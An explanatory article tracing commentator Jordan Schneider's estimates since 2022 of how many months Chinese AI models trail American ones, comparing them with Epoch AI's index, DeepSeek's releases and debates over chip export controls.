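# Jordan Schneider's estimates of how far China lags the United States in AI

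## His own summary of the gap, how it is measured, and his view before ChatGPT

Jordan Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has often commented on how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones. Analysts usually measure this gap, or lag, as the number of months between the release of a leading American model and the release of the first Chinese model that performs as well. The gap helps in judging whether US restrictions on chip sales to China are working and how long American companies have to fix security flaws in their software before Chinese models can find them too.

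Schneider gave his most compact account of the gap's history in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a podcast episode that the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, released on 28 July 2026. When the Council's Sebastian Mallaby asked how big the gap was, Schneider replied that since ChatGPT it had gone from 18 months to nine, then back up to 12, and was "maybe now down to six months".

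Schneider's one-sentence summary covers more than three and a half years in hindsight, so it isn't evidence of what he would have said in, for example, 2023. He named no benchmark and gave no dates for the four figures. A little later he added that Chinese models were "only five or six months behind", whereas two months earlier they had been "more like 9 to 12". By that account, the latest drop happened between roughly late May and late July 2026, but the earlier changes remain undated.

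The transcript is also machine-generated, and the Council warns that it may contain errors. Some are obvious, such as "touchy BT" for ChatGPT. Schneider's second remark repeats the last two figures in a slightly different form, so those are probably not transcription errors, but it doesn't repeat the 18 or the nine.

Schneider is a well-placed observer of Chinese technology, but he does not test models. He studied history at Yale, worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater and moved to Beijing in 2017 for a graduate programme at Peking University. He started ChinaTalk during his three years in China, where he also worked at the short-video company Kuaishou. By his own account, he was about the third foreigner among its 3,000 staff and spent most of his time there recording podcasts. ChinaTalk now has a research team of about five. He told Mallaby that the team had "run the numbers" on how many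 AI chips each side can get, but he did not mention a similar calculation for his estimates of the lag.

### How a lag in months is calculated

In an invented example, an American lab releases a model on 1 January that scores 60 on some test, and another on 1 June that scores 70. On 1 September a Chinese lab releases a model that scores 61. The Chinese model has matched the January model after eight months, so the lag is eight months. The lag behind the June model is not yet known, but it is at least three months and grows every day until a Chinese model scores 70.

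The measured lag can depend on the test. If the Chinese model scores 71 on programming problems where the June model scored 70, the lag on programming is three months. Results varied in a similar way for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) went through the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

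Estimates of the gap based on Kimi K3 alone varied. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, while the "conventional wisdom" put it six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Mallaby asked Schneider specifically about Kimi K3, and Schneider put the gap at five or six months.

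The measured gap also depends on who does the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing office, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own technical report, which had presented it as much closer to the American models.

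The size of the gap also depends on whether one counts models that a lab has built but not released, or has released only to some users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026 and rolled it out gradually. Anyone who counts Mythos from April is comparing China with a stronger American model than someone who counts only publicly available models.

The starting date can matter almost as much. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so any lag behind o3 is nearly four months longer if measured from the announcement rather than the release.

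All of this concerns who has the best model, which is a separate question from who has the most compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains AI models and runs them for users. Schneider pointed out to Mallaby that training a model takes much less compute than serving it at scale. A country short of chips can therefore build an excellent model but be unable to offer it to everyone who wants it. Schneider considers compute a better guide to the long run than who has the best model.

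Who uses AI most widely is a separate question, partly because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough hardware can then run it. When an American cloud company serves a Chinese model on its own chips, China's chip shortage does not limit that use. Inside China the shortage does limit use, and chips are not the only constraint. As a guest on ChinaTalk in May 2023, Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, discussed his argument that China is weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it, and that most comparisons cover only invention. His argument does not depend on the size of the model gap.

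### Epoch AI's estimate since 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best independent series to compare with Schneider's. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model to top the index in that period has been American.

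For each day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at that level or below. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It leaves out the first record-holder from each country (LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B) because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier when the data begin.

On the daily count, a halving of the lag within two months, such as Schneider described in July 2026, can come from one good Chinese release and need not mean that Chinese labs have picked up speed. In the invented case, suppose that until September the best Chinese model scored 50, the same as the American leader of the previous December. On 31 August the lag is eight months. On 1 September the new Chinese model scores 61, a level that the American leader did not exceed until June, and the lag drops to three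 months overnight. It then grows by a day each day until the next strong Chinese release.

The longest lag in the series is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The newest models in Epoch AI's table date from December 2025, and by then, eight months after o3's release, no Chinese model had passed it. The margin is small, though. o3 scores 146.8 on the index, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 score 145.3. Epoch AI's confidence interval for o3 alone runs from 144.5 to 148.8, so the scores are too imprecise to show whether Qwen3 had caught up. The earlier of the two Qwen3 versions came out in July 2025, little more than three months after o3.

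Schneider's series and Epoch AI's index both show the widest gap early on, and neither shows China taking the lead. His estimates of nine, 12 and six months fall within Epoch AI's range, but his 18 months is four months longer than any gap Epoch AI measured. Three of his four figures are also above Epoch AI's average, so on the whole he remembers a larger American lead than the index shows. Because he gave no dates, nobody can check whether his rise from nine to 12 months matches one of the times the gap widened in the index.

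The sharpest disagreement concerns the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's US-China series does not reach that far, but its researchers have published a related comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published on 29 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026) reported that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January, up from three in an October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI put the gap at eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

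This is a reasonable stand-in for the Chinese lag, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but it is inexact, since some open models are American and some Chinese ones are closed. Two months after late May 2026, Schneider recalled that the lag at almost exactly that time had been nine to 12 months. That is more than twice Epoch AI's figure and also above the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. He did not say how he reached his estimate, but he may have been counting Mythos, giving more weight to private tests, or going by general impression.

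### Before ChatGPT

Schneider told Mallaby that he remembered conversations "even like five years ago", around 2021, about what would decide the contest. Models depend on training data, algorithms (the methods of building and training them) and compute. The idea was that the two countries would end up roughly even in data and algorithms, and that compute would matter in the long run.

In 2026, he explained in hindsight that a country can steal a rival's trained models, copy its methods and pay its own graduates to label data, but that chips depend on factories and specialised tools, which are much harder to get. He did not tell Mallaby whose idea it had been or whether he had accepted it at the time, and he did not express it as a number of months.

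ChinaTalk covered Chinese AI in those years, but the comparisons on record are its guests'. When the show launched under its first name, ChinaEconTalk, the Sinica Podcast carried a joint episode in which Ding explained how China compared with the rest of the world in AI. In ChinaTalk's *East Asian AI* (9 August 2019), Dongwoo Kim of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada discussed progress in China, Japan and Korea. *AI Basic Research in China and the US* (22 May 2020), recorded in late February, featured Zach Arnold and Ashwin Acharya, who had studied the Chinese state's spending on AI research. The published notes to these episodes contain no estimate of the gap from Schneider, but they are summaries and could have left out a passing remark.

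In June 2021, a team under Jie Tang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, unveiled a version of its Wu Dao model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* called it the largest natural-language model in the world. Judged by size alone, China would have been ahead. The release was an obvious occasion to comment on the gap, but Schneider is not known to have commented publicly on Wu Dao.

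Size turned out to be a poor guide, and research on the period also casts some doubt on the idea that algorithms would even out. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviewed 26 large Chinese models. One of the pair later said in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that none of the labs had shown anything like InstructGPT, OpenAI's technique of using human feedback to make a model's answers more useful. The review covered only 2020 to 2022 and may have missed unpublished work. Still, Chinese labs appear to have lacked a technique as well as hardware just before ChatGPT. The view that Schneider recalled could still be right as a long-run forecast, but it would have been wrong as a description of 2022.

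In October 2022, one month before ChatGPT's release, the United States imposed export controls on advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The chip rules require a licence for sales to any user based in China, not just the military, as the podcast Your Undivided Attention noted in a correction. Looking back, Schneider attached great importance to this timing. According to the summary of a December 2025 interview, *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race*, the controls had created an American advantage that would last for years.

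A ChinaTalk episode with Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology might show what Schneider thought nearer the time, but its notes include no estimate of the lag from him. ChinaTalk introduced the episode with the questions "Do export controls work? And will they work for AI?" The notes are undated. Their cover picture was made with the image generator Midjourney, so the episode is from 2022 or later, but it could have come out before or after the controls.

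The earliest dated ChinaTalk text that sets out the idea he later recalled is *AI Compute 101* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), published on 22 February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. In it, Welch and Schneider listed data, algorithms and computing power as the "AI triad" and asked how to make sense of "compute's outsized role". The piece accompanied a podcast with the researcher Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller. In the podcast notes, dated 3 February, Schneider wrote that he had spent "the past few weeks obsessed with" Heim's reading list on compute. This suggests he had only recently begun studying the subject in depth. It does not rule out the conversations of 2021, but the only evidence for them is his own memory five years later.

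## From ChatGPT to mid-2024: how wide he thought the American lead was

Between ChatGPT's release and mid-2024, Schneider seems not to have given a public figure for the gap. He compared the two countries in words, mostly in questions to guests and in comments he inserted into colleagues' articles. His figure of 18 months dates from 2026. ChinaTalk reserves the second half of many transcripts for paying subscribers, so he may have given an earlier figure there.

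Schneider came closest to giving an estimate in September 2023, when he asked a guest why Chinese models were "lagging so far behind Western models". That autumn he co-wrote an essay arguing that the West could not count on staying ahead. He probably thought the American lead was wide but would not last.

### Before GPT-4

In February 2023 the Chinese business reporter Xiao Fang blamed China's weak chatbots partly on the poor state of the Chinese-language internet. English made up 60.4% of the content on the world's top ten million websites and Chinese only 1.4%, according to the article, which Zhang (2023) translated in *China's ChatGPT Fever*. Schneider inserted the comment "so much for China's 'data advantage'", mocking the common belief that a huge population and weak privacy laws would give Chinese labs more training data. But in a second comment he wrote that he had a hunch the quality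 of discussion in a language would not determine how good its models were.

He was just as skeptical of the search company Baidu's claim that its command of Chinese would give ERNIE, its forthcoming rival to ChatGPT, an edge. In a note to Zhang's *Countdown to ERNIE* (2023), he wrote that ChatGPT was already very good at Chinese despite having had very little human feedback in Mandarin. If skills carry over between languages that easily, Baidu's command of Chinese gives it no advantage, but Chinese labs can also make up for a shortage of good Chinese text by training on English.

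Schneider's view on compute was less settled than it later became. In the February podcast with Heim and Miller, he asked whether people already agreed on the relative importance of data, algorithms and compute. Heim said they did not, but that nobody could do without compute. Schneider then asked whether algorithms and data might get so good that compute stopped being the limit. Heim answered that some trained systems could run on a phone, but that training them, or serving a million users a day, took data centres. Heim later added that the compute used to train leading systems had doubled every six months for a decade. Schneider suggested that open-source projects might have less money than OpenAI but "far more brains". He also imagined a future in which competing would take tens of billions of dollars of government support. In the public half of the conversation, he did not say what any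 of this meant for China.

In *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), published on 9 March, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that cutting research ties would not leave China behind, because AI researchers publish their results online for anyone to copy. Schneider thought this openness might not survive. "My bet is that the culture loses," he said, since a company that kept its methods secret could offer researchers four times the salary. He did not say so, but such secrecy would close off one of the easiest ways for Chinese labs to keep up. Sheehan, rather than Schneider, answered the episode's advertised question of who was really winning the AI race, in the half reserved for subscribers.

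### The GPT-4 episode

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and ChinaTalk recorded an "emergency podcast" the next day. The transcript, *GPT-4* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), is the fullest record of what Schneider thought about the competition that spring. His guests were the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz; Nathan Labenz, who had tested the model for OpenAI before its release; and Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

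Schneider said he did not see how anyone could take the racing out of AI "if there is a peer competitor with the US" that regards the technology as strategic. He was talking about China's ambitions and did not say that its models were as good as American ones. When Labenz said he hoped for better relations, Schneider answered that there was "not really a dance partner on the other side".

Labenz then guessed that only ten to twenty organisations in the world could still build the very largest models, because OpenAI had cut its prices so far that rivals would struggle to make a profit. Schneider expected the Chinese companies ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to be among them. He credited them with "having the resources to play in this space", a weaker claim than saying they would match OpenAI. He said only "we'll see whatever the hell that is" about ERNIE, which was due out the following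 day.

The line in the transcript that sounds most like a claim of a wide lead came from Mittelsteadt, not Schneider. Mittelsteadt asked the others to imagine a scenario "in which we are so far ahead of China" that Chinese companies gave up competing, and doubted that those companies would then want to steal American models, whose training data reflected liberal democracy.

Schneider disagreed, saying that once a GPT-5 or GPT-6 could make a country's scientists smarter and transform its economy, Beijing would put up with "some college kids asking their pirated GPT-6 what happened in Tiananmen". He was following his guest's hypothetical. Elsewhere in the conversation he treated even American leadership as an open question, speaking of what would happen "if it turns out that the US models end up being the best ones". He also found it hard to say what being in the lead meant when the technology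 was changing so fast.

ERNIE was a disappointment, and ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* for 2023 lists posts titled "ERNIE Fails", from that spring, and "How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure", from later in the year. Jeffrey Ding told Asterisk in June that ERNIE performed worse than ChatGPT on many language benchmarks. He thought that outsiders consistently overestimated Chinese AI, and that each new Chinese model set off another round of hype. Unlike Schneider, Ding put a figure on the lag, saying that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

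Schneider's own conversation with Ding, which ChinaTalk published in July as *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), was mostly about how technology spreads through an economy. Schneider asked whether China would struggle with this even if it developed "roughly equal powerful base algorithms like GPT-4". Ding thought it would. On the global indexes he had examined, China ranked about 30 places lower for spreading technology than for inventing it. Schneider's question suggests that he thought China could realistically match GPT-4, though he was not forecasting that it would.

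### A wide lead that would not hold

By September he was disappointed with the Chinese labs. In his show notes for an interview with the investor James Wang, *Deep Tech VC On AI, Chips, and US-China Competition* (Schneider, 2023), he promised to explain why China's AI companies "have been underperforming my expectations". In ChinaTalk's transcript he named ERNIE as a model that lagged far behind, and wondered why, since the research papers and the data were public. Wang's answer, which he called speculation, was that Chinese companies had to put a lot of effort into complying with regulations and that many entrepreneurs had lost heart or wanted to leave the country.

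That autumn, Schneider and Mittelsteadt wrote an essay for the magazine Noema that was more optimistic about China's chances. Schneider published excerpts in ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* under the heading "The West's AI Lead Won't Hold". He and Mittelsteadt argued that Chinese researchers could get close to the frontier just by reading published papers, and that Chinese companies could lure top talent with salaries in the millions. "Models will be stolen," they wrote, and if the best models came from open-source development, both countries would have them anyway. They also doubted that export controls would preserve the lead, because Nvidia was designing chips to get around the rules, smuggling was "a relatively trivial task" and Chinese companies could rent banned chips in foreign data centres.

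In ChinaTalk's *Purge Baby Purge, Jordan Wrong on China AI*, published on 27 October, a columnist who writes as L-Squared argued that this gave China too much credit. L-Squared pointed out that talent was instead moving to the United States, where most of the top Chinese researchers among authors at a major 2019 machine-learning conference had gone. L-Squared also objected to the essay's description of Beijing's regulation as "unexpectedly light", when companies needed official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Wang had told Schneider much the same a few weeks earlier.

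Schneider described a wide American lead in September 2023, but he also argued that it would not last, and his own columnist criticised him for overrating China. The common picture of him as someone who claimed a wide American lead is therefore only partly accurate for that year.

In November, L-Squared and Irene Zhang's *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test* compared three Chinese chatbots with GPT-4 on five kinds of office work, with two prompts for each. The best was Kimi, from Moonshot AI, then a seven-month-old start-up. They judged it close to GPT-4 in some respects and doubted the claim by Helen Toner and her co-authors, in Foreign Affairs that June, that China trailed by "years, not months". ERNIE did badly, for example summarising an interview about development in Kenya as a comparison of North and South Tasmania.

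These were his staff's conclusions, and Schneider did not adopt them in public. In his notes for a year-end podcast, *US-China Tech in 2023* (Schneider, 2023), he linked to the test and described it as "ChinaTalk's attempt to benchmark Chinese models". Competition between AI models is one of the topics in the podcast's transcript, *Top 5 US-China Tech Stories* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), but in the public half he did not say who was ahead.

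His next known discussion of the subject was on an episode of Lambert and Gilbert's podcast The Retort titled *How the US could lose (and win!) against China in AI*. It is probably the same recording as a joint episode on ChinaTalk, since both descriptions mention French competition. A list of ChinaTalk episodes dates the joint episode to 15 January 2024. In his notes, Schneider asked "can France overtake China in AI??" The line is a teaser, but he probably would not have written it if he had thought China was level with the United States.

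### Testing the 18 months

GPT-4 is the best test of his later estimate of an 18-month lag, which would mean that no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until September 2024.

Earlier, in November 2023, ERNIE had scored higher than GPT-4 in one category of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, but L-Squared and Zhang found that hard to square with their own experience. In ChinaTalk's *GPT-4 vs China's Top LLM*, the second part of the test, they noted that GPT-4 was 17 points ahead of Kimi on SuperCLUE overall. They were probably referring to the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 89. That would give Kimi about 72, three points below the older GPT-4 and one above GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was only four points behind the older GPT-4, although GPT-4 was a far better model, so a score near GPT-4's is weak evidence of similar ability. L-Squared and Zhang called their own method "far from rigorous".

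In April 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University tested 14 models and found the foreign ones still ahead overall, though the Chinese models did better on Chinese-language tasks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*. But foreign labs had released stronger models since GPT-4, so a Chinese model could have trailed the leaders in this test and still equalled the original GPT-4. The same month, the Chinese company SenseTime announced that, by its own assessment, its SenseChat V5 matched or beat GPT-4 Turbo. ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* treated this as a claim to be tested.

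The best-supported date is therefore May 2024, from Epoch AI's index, which makes the lag 14 months. The lag was shorter for everyday office work, since about eight months after GPT-4's release, Kimi came close to matching it.

Two interpretations would bring the figure closer to 18 months. Schneider may have meant the gap when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Epoch AI's series does not go back that far, and the most recent comparison at that time was Ding's for GPT-3, which gives 18 to 24 months. Or he may have counted from when OpenAI had the model, not from its release. Labenz told him in the GPT-4 episode that OpenAI had had something similarly powerful "a good six months ago", which would lengthen the gap from 14 months to 20. Schneider has not said which he meant, if either.

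### How his expectations from these months turned out

He was largely right about the big companies. His low expectations of Baidu's ERNIE held for the first version but not for later ones, since ERNIE 4.0 was one of the two best Chinese models in the Tsinghua test. By April 2024, Alibaba's Qwen models were among the strongest open ones on SuperCLUE, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. ByteDance was competitive at least in video. Its head of research, Li Hang, said its video generator had been the best until OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, according to Bit Wise's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024). These results don't show where Tencent stood.

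But he did not mention the start-ups. Zhipu AI made one of the two best Chinese models in the Tsinghua test, and SuperCLUE's top group included models from Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and MiniMax. He could not have named Moonshot in March 2023 because it did not exist until the following month. Still, he had picked his four companies for their resources, and Moonshot had reportedly raised only about $270 million by late 2023. DeepSeek, which he also did not name, later became a much bigger surprise.

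Schneider expected openness to disappear. He was right about the leading American labs, which do not publish their best models, but wrong about the companies trying to catch up with them. Li Hang, citing the computer scientist Harry Shum, explained that the best company has no reason to give its model away, while the third or fourth may gain an advantage by doing so. Most of the leading Chinese models are now open-weight, so openness has survived mainly in China.

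Beijing has not had to make the trade he described over Tiananmen, because Chinese companies built chatbots that were both useful and censored. In the November 2023 test, Kimi refused every question about Taiwan but handled most office tasks about as well as GPT-4. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* likewise found that the controls restricted what models would discuss without ruining their other answers. Schneider was right that political sensitivity would not keep China from using powerful models. Ding had been more pessimistic, telling Asterisk that censorship would make it very hard for Chinese companies to offer public chatbots.

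His most precise forecast came in the autumn of 2023, when he wrote that China was "perhaps a year or two off" from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. By his 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he was arguing that chips were much harder for China to get than data or algorithms.

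## Late 2024 and 2025: what DeepSeek changed in his estimate

Schneider's first known public figure for the gap comes from about July 2024, half a year before the Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous. On Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, he said that venture-backed Chinese companies were publishing models "maybe six months behind the leading edge", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. The machine-made transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the speaker quoted here talks about ChinaTalk as his own publication and mentions Moonshot, a mention the other guest soon credits to "Jordan".

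That figure doesn't fit the history he gave in 2026, in which the gap did not fall to six months until that year. In mid-2024 he already thought the gap was as small as he did two years later. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 therefore seems to have confirmed his estimate more than changed it.

He did not see which company would cause the stir, though. The developers he named in that answer were Zhipu, Moonshot and Baidu.

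### What ChinaTalk's readers knew

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 27 November 2024, ChinaTalk published a translation of an interview he had given that July. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same results. Weaker model design and training methods doubled the amount they needed, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cited.

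In a comment inserted into the translation, Schneider wrote that people need years of experience to be useful in chipmaking, but that a "really sharp and hungry 20something" could push AI algorithms forward. He added that China had many such people.

A few weeks later, probably in December, he recorded an episode with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim, his guests from early 2023. In the show notes, Schneider described Chinese labs' progress on algorithms as "surprising to everyone but regular ChinaTalk listeners!"

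The boast is partly fair. ChinaTalk published a second translation on 9 December and an analysis by Schneider and Lily Ottinger on 12 January. In *DeepSeek*, a survey of Chinese reactions, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that even people in China's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December.

But ChinaTalk published the translation only after DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model, and Schneider is not known to have predicted that a Chinese lab would match OpenAI's newest kind of model within months. When ChinaTalk looked back on 2024, he picked as his biggest stories ones about American chip research, the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and his travels. A reader who appears to be James Wang, Schneider's guest in autumn 2023, commented under the Liang translation that he had told ChinaTalk back then that he expected China to lag for a while, and that he was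 now rethinking why.

### How long DeepSeek took to match o1

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, which helps it notice mistakes but uses more compute per question. OpenAI had introduced this approach with o1 but had not published how it trained that model.

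DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years, told Schneider that many people had refused to believe OpenAI's o1 could be based on something so simple. R1 showed that a Chinese lab could quickly reproduce an important American advance from the outside. It did not show that China had caught up, because OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, a month earlier.

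The length of the delay depends on which releases one compares.

| American release | DeepSeek release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1 preview, about 20 November 2024 | about 69 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days |

The last row understates DeepSeek's lag, because anyone could study o1-preview's behaviour for almost three months before the full o1 came out. The second row, at a little over four months, better measures how long DeepSeek took to turn a public American advance into a finished model of its own.

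The lag is much longer if it is counted from when OpenAI had the idea. In a forum discussion of the preview, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), one commenter used press reports to date OpenAI's underlying breakthrough to about June or July 2023, roughly a year and a half before R1. The date is a guess, but it shows how a lab can look two months behind in products and much further behind in research.

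Brundage put the lag at "about two months" in Schneider's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025), recorded four days after R1's release. That is closest to the interval between the previews of o1 and R1, although he may have rounded up the interval between their full releases. Schneider neither disputed nor adopted the figure.

Chinese insiders thought the overall gap was wider than that. At a closed meeting on 26 January, whose notes Schneider and colleagues translated, researchers and investors concluded that China was three to nine months behind, rather than the two years outsiders had believed. Schneider's estimate of six months, made the previous summer, is in the middle of their range.

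### What he thought DeepSeek had done right

Schneider did not give his own estimate of the lag in months in the Brundage episode or in one with the investor Kevin Xu about a week later. He also discussed DeepSeek on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, which CNAS's *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025) lists under 31 January, and in WBUR's seven-minute radio segment *The implications of DeepSeek* (2025). The published descriptions of those two appearances do not include an estimate either.

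He talked much more about why DeepSeek had succeeded. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the interview with Xu, he compared the company to OpenAI before ChatGPT. Both had a young chief executive with a long-term vision and little interest in early profits, employed about 150 people, and paid well for exceptional young researchers. DeepSeek also had no performance targets or rival internal teams, whereas he presumed Tencent, Alibaba and even Google were under pressure to show a return on their models.

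Xu warned against treating DeepSeek as typical of China. An affiliated hedge fund financed it, and it had run its own data centre since about 2019, so its engineers knew how to use their hardware efficiently. If he was right, R1 was weaker evidence about other Chinese labs than about DeepSeek.

By March, Schneider also blamed the United States for DeepSeek's supply of talent. According to TBPN Digest's *Jordan Schneider on ChinaTalk* (2025), he said its engineers would once have gone to American universities, but better pay in China, anti-Asian sentiment during Trump's first term and Covid travel restrictions had kept them at home. He added that the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to become efficient before American labs did.

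### Whether R1 discredited the export controls

American technology shares fell sharply on Monday 27 January. DeepSeek had said it trained V3 with a fraction of its American rivals' resources and without the latest chips, as Justin Hendrix explained in Tech Policy Press' *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink*. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed.

There was a good case for that view. The controls were meant to keep China away from the frontier, but a Chinese lab had come close to it anyway. The controls may even have helped, since Brundage himself accepted that they had made DeepSeek's efficiency more likely. Schneider also asked Brundage about the problem of distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If followers could make something "95 percent as good" that way, American companies would be paying for supercomputers whose benefits their rivals could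 copy.

Schneider did not think the controls had failed. He told Brundage that if they were useless, nobody in China would want to buy the chips. Liang had made a similar point in July 2024, when he said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that the ban on advanced chips was holding it back.

This answers the claim that chips no longer matter, but it doesn't show that the controls were keeping Chinese models far behind. DeepSeek could badly want more chips and still be only a few months behind without them. Settling the point would require knowing how fast DeepSeek would have moved with unlimited chips. Xu thought Chinese labs would have got much further, but he was guessing too.

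Heim had made a better argument before R1 came out, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. The first version of the controls let Nvidia sell China a modified chip that was just as effective, and the US government did not close that loophole until October 2023. DeepSeek had also reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a lab could do under controls that worked from the start.

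In the same episode, Schneider argued that reasoning models made the case for controls "even stronger". If a model runs for minutes or an hour before it answers, a country needs far more chips to use it widely. This is a different defence of the controls, because it holds even if Chinese models become as good as American ones.

He seems to have realised this. He asked Brundage whether Washington would need to justify the controls more openly if fast following continued, and called the Biden administration's focus on military uses "somewhat disingenuous". He thought differences in economic growth had done much to decide the Cold War, and that AI could have a similar effect. A country would want "a hundred von Neumanns rather than five", he said, referring to the mathematician John von Neumann.

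His position had changed since autumn 2023, when he and Matthew Mittelsteadt doubted that export controls would preserve the American lead. He now told Xu that if AI had even a double-digit chance of soon producing a dramatic military advantage, "you have to take all this export control stuff really seriously". He regretted the loss to everyone who might benefit from the technology.

But he also told Xu that there were "tons of chips floating around" in China, some held by local governments, and that a big Chinese cloud company might give DeepSeek ten times the compute it had. Miller had noted that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States. If both were right, DeepSeek was short of chips in early 2025 partly because others in China had them, and the controls were not yet holding the whole country back as much as Liang's complaint suggests.

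### Did the gap widen again in 2025?

In his 2026 account, the gap went back up from nine months to 12. He is not known to have said this in 2025 or to have named a cause. His notes to a mid-2025 episode with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, on the state of Chinese AI six months after DeepSeek, give no figure, and neither does the published description of his December interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning.

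DeepSeek did lose momentum. Gwern.net's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists a report that the launch of R2 had stalled because the chief executive was unhappy with the model's progress, and an article by Zvi Mowshowitz about an update to R1, titled "DeepSeek-R1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment". But other Chinese labs kept making progress. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 proved in July that a company without a hedge fund behind it could repeat DeepSeek's success, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax followed.

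A chip shortage is the explanation that best fits Schneider's general views. Heim had predicted in late 2024 that the gap might widen again once training required millions of chips. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* summarises a leaked 2026 talk to investors in which Liang still considered access to compute the main difference between the two countries. But Schneider's own comments in March 2025 count against this explanation for 2025. According to TBPN Digest, he thought China had stockpiled enough memory chips to keep training models for at least two more years.

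The gap may not have widened in 2025. Schneider told the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026 that two months earlier the lag had been nine to 12 months, so his 12-month figure could refer to that spring, just after Anthropic announced Mythos. If so, a single strong American model could have caused the widening. Epoch AI's index is too imprecise to show whether the gap widened in 2025.

### Private competition and free models

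In the December interview, Schneider argued that private money and market competition drive Chinese AI, not central planning, according to the description of *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race*. He had already made the argument on Bloomberg's podcast in 2024, when he said that many of the government's own model projects had little substance. DeepSeek and the companies that followed it support his argument, since none of them was a state project. But the state did have some involvement, as Xu had mentioned that some Chinese labs answered to state-backed investors. Private investors had also passed over the lab that did best, since Liang had tried to raise venture capital and failed.

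Schneider also said that Chinese labs published their models' weights out of necessity, because they could not open up the kind of lead in quality that made customers pay for OpenAI's models. In 2026 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the practice began because the models "were not that good" and nobody would have tried them otherwise.

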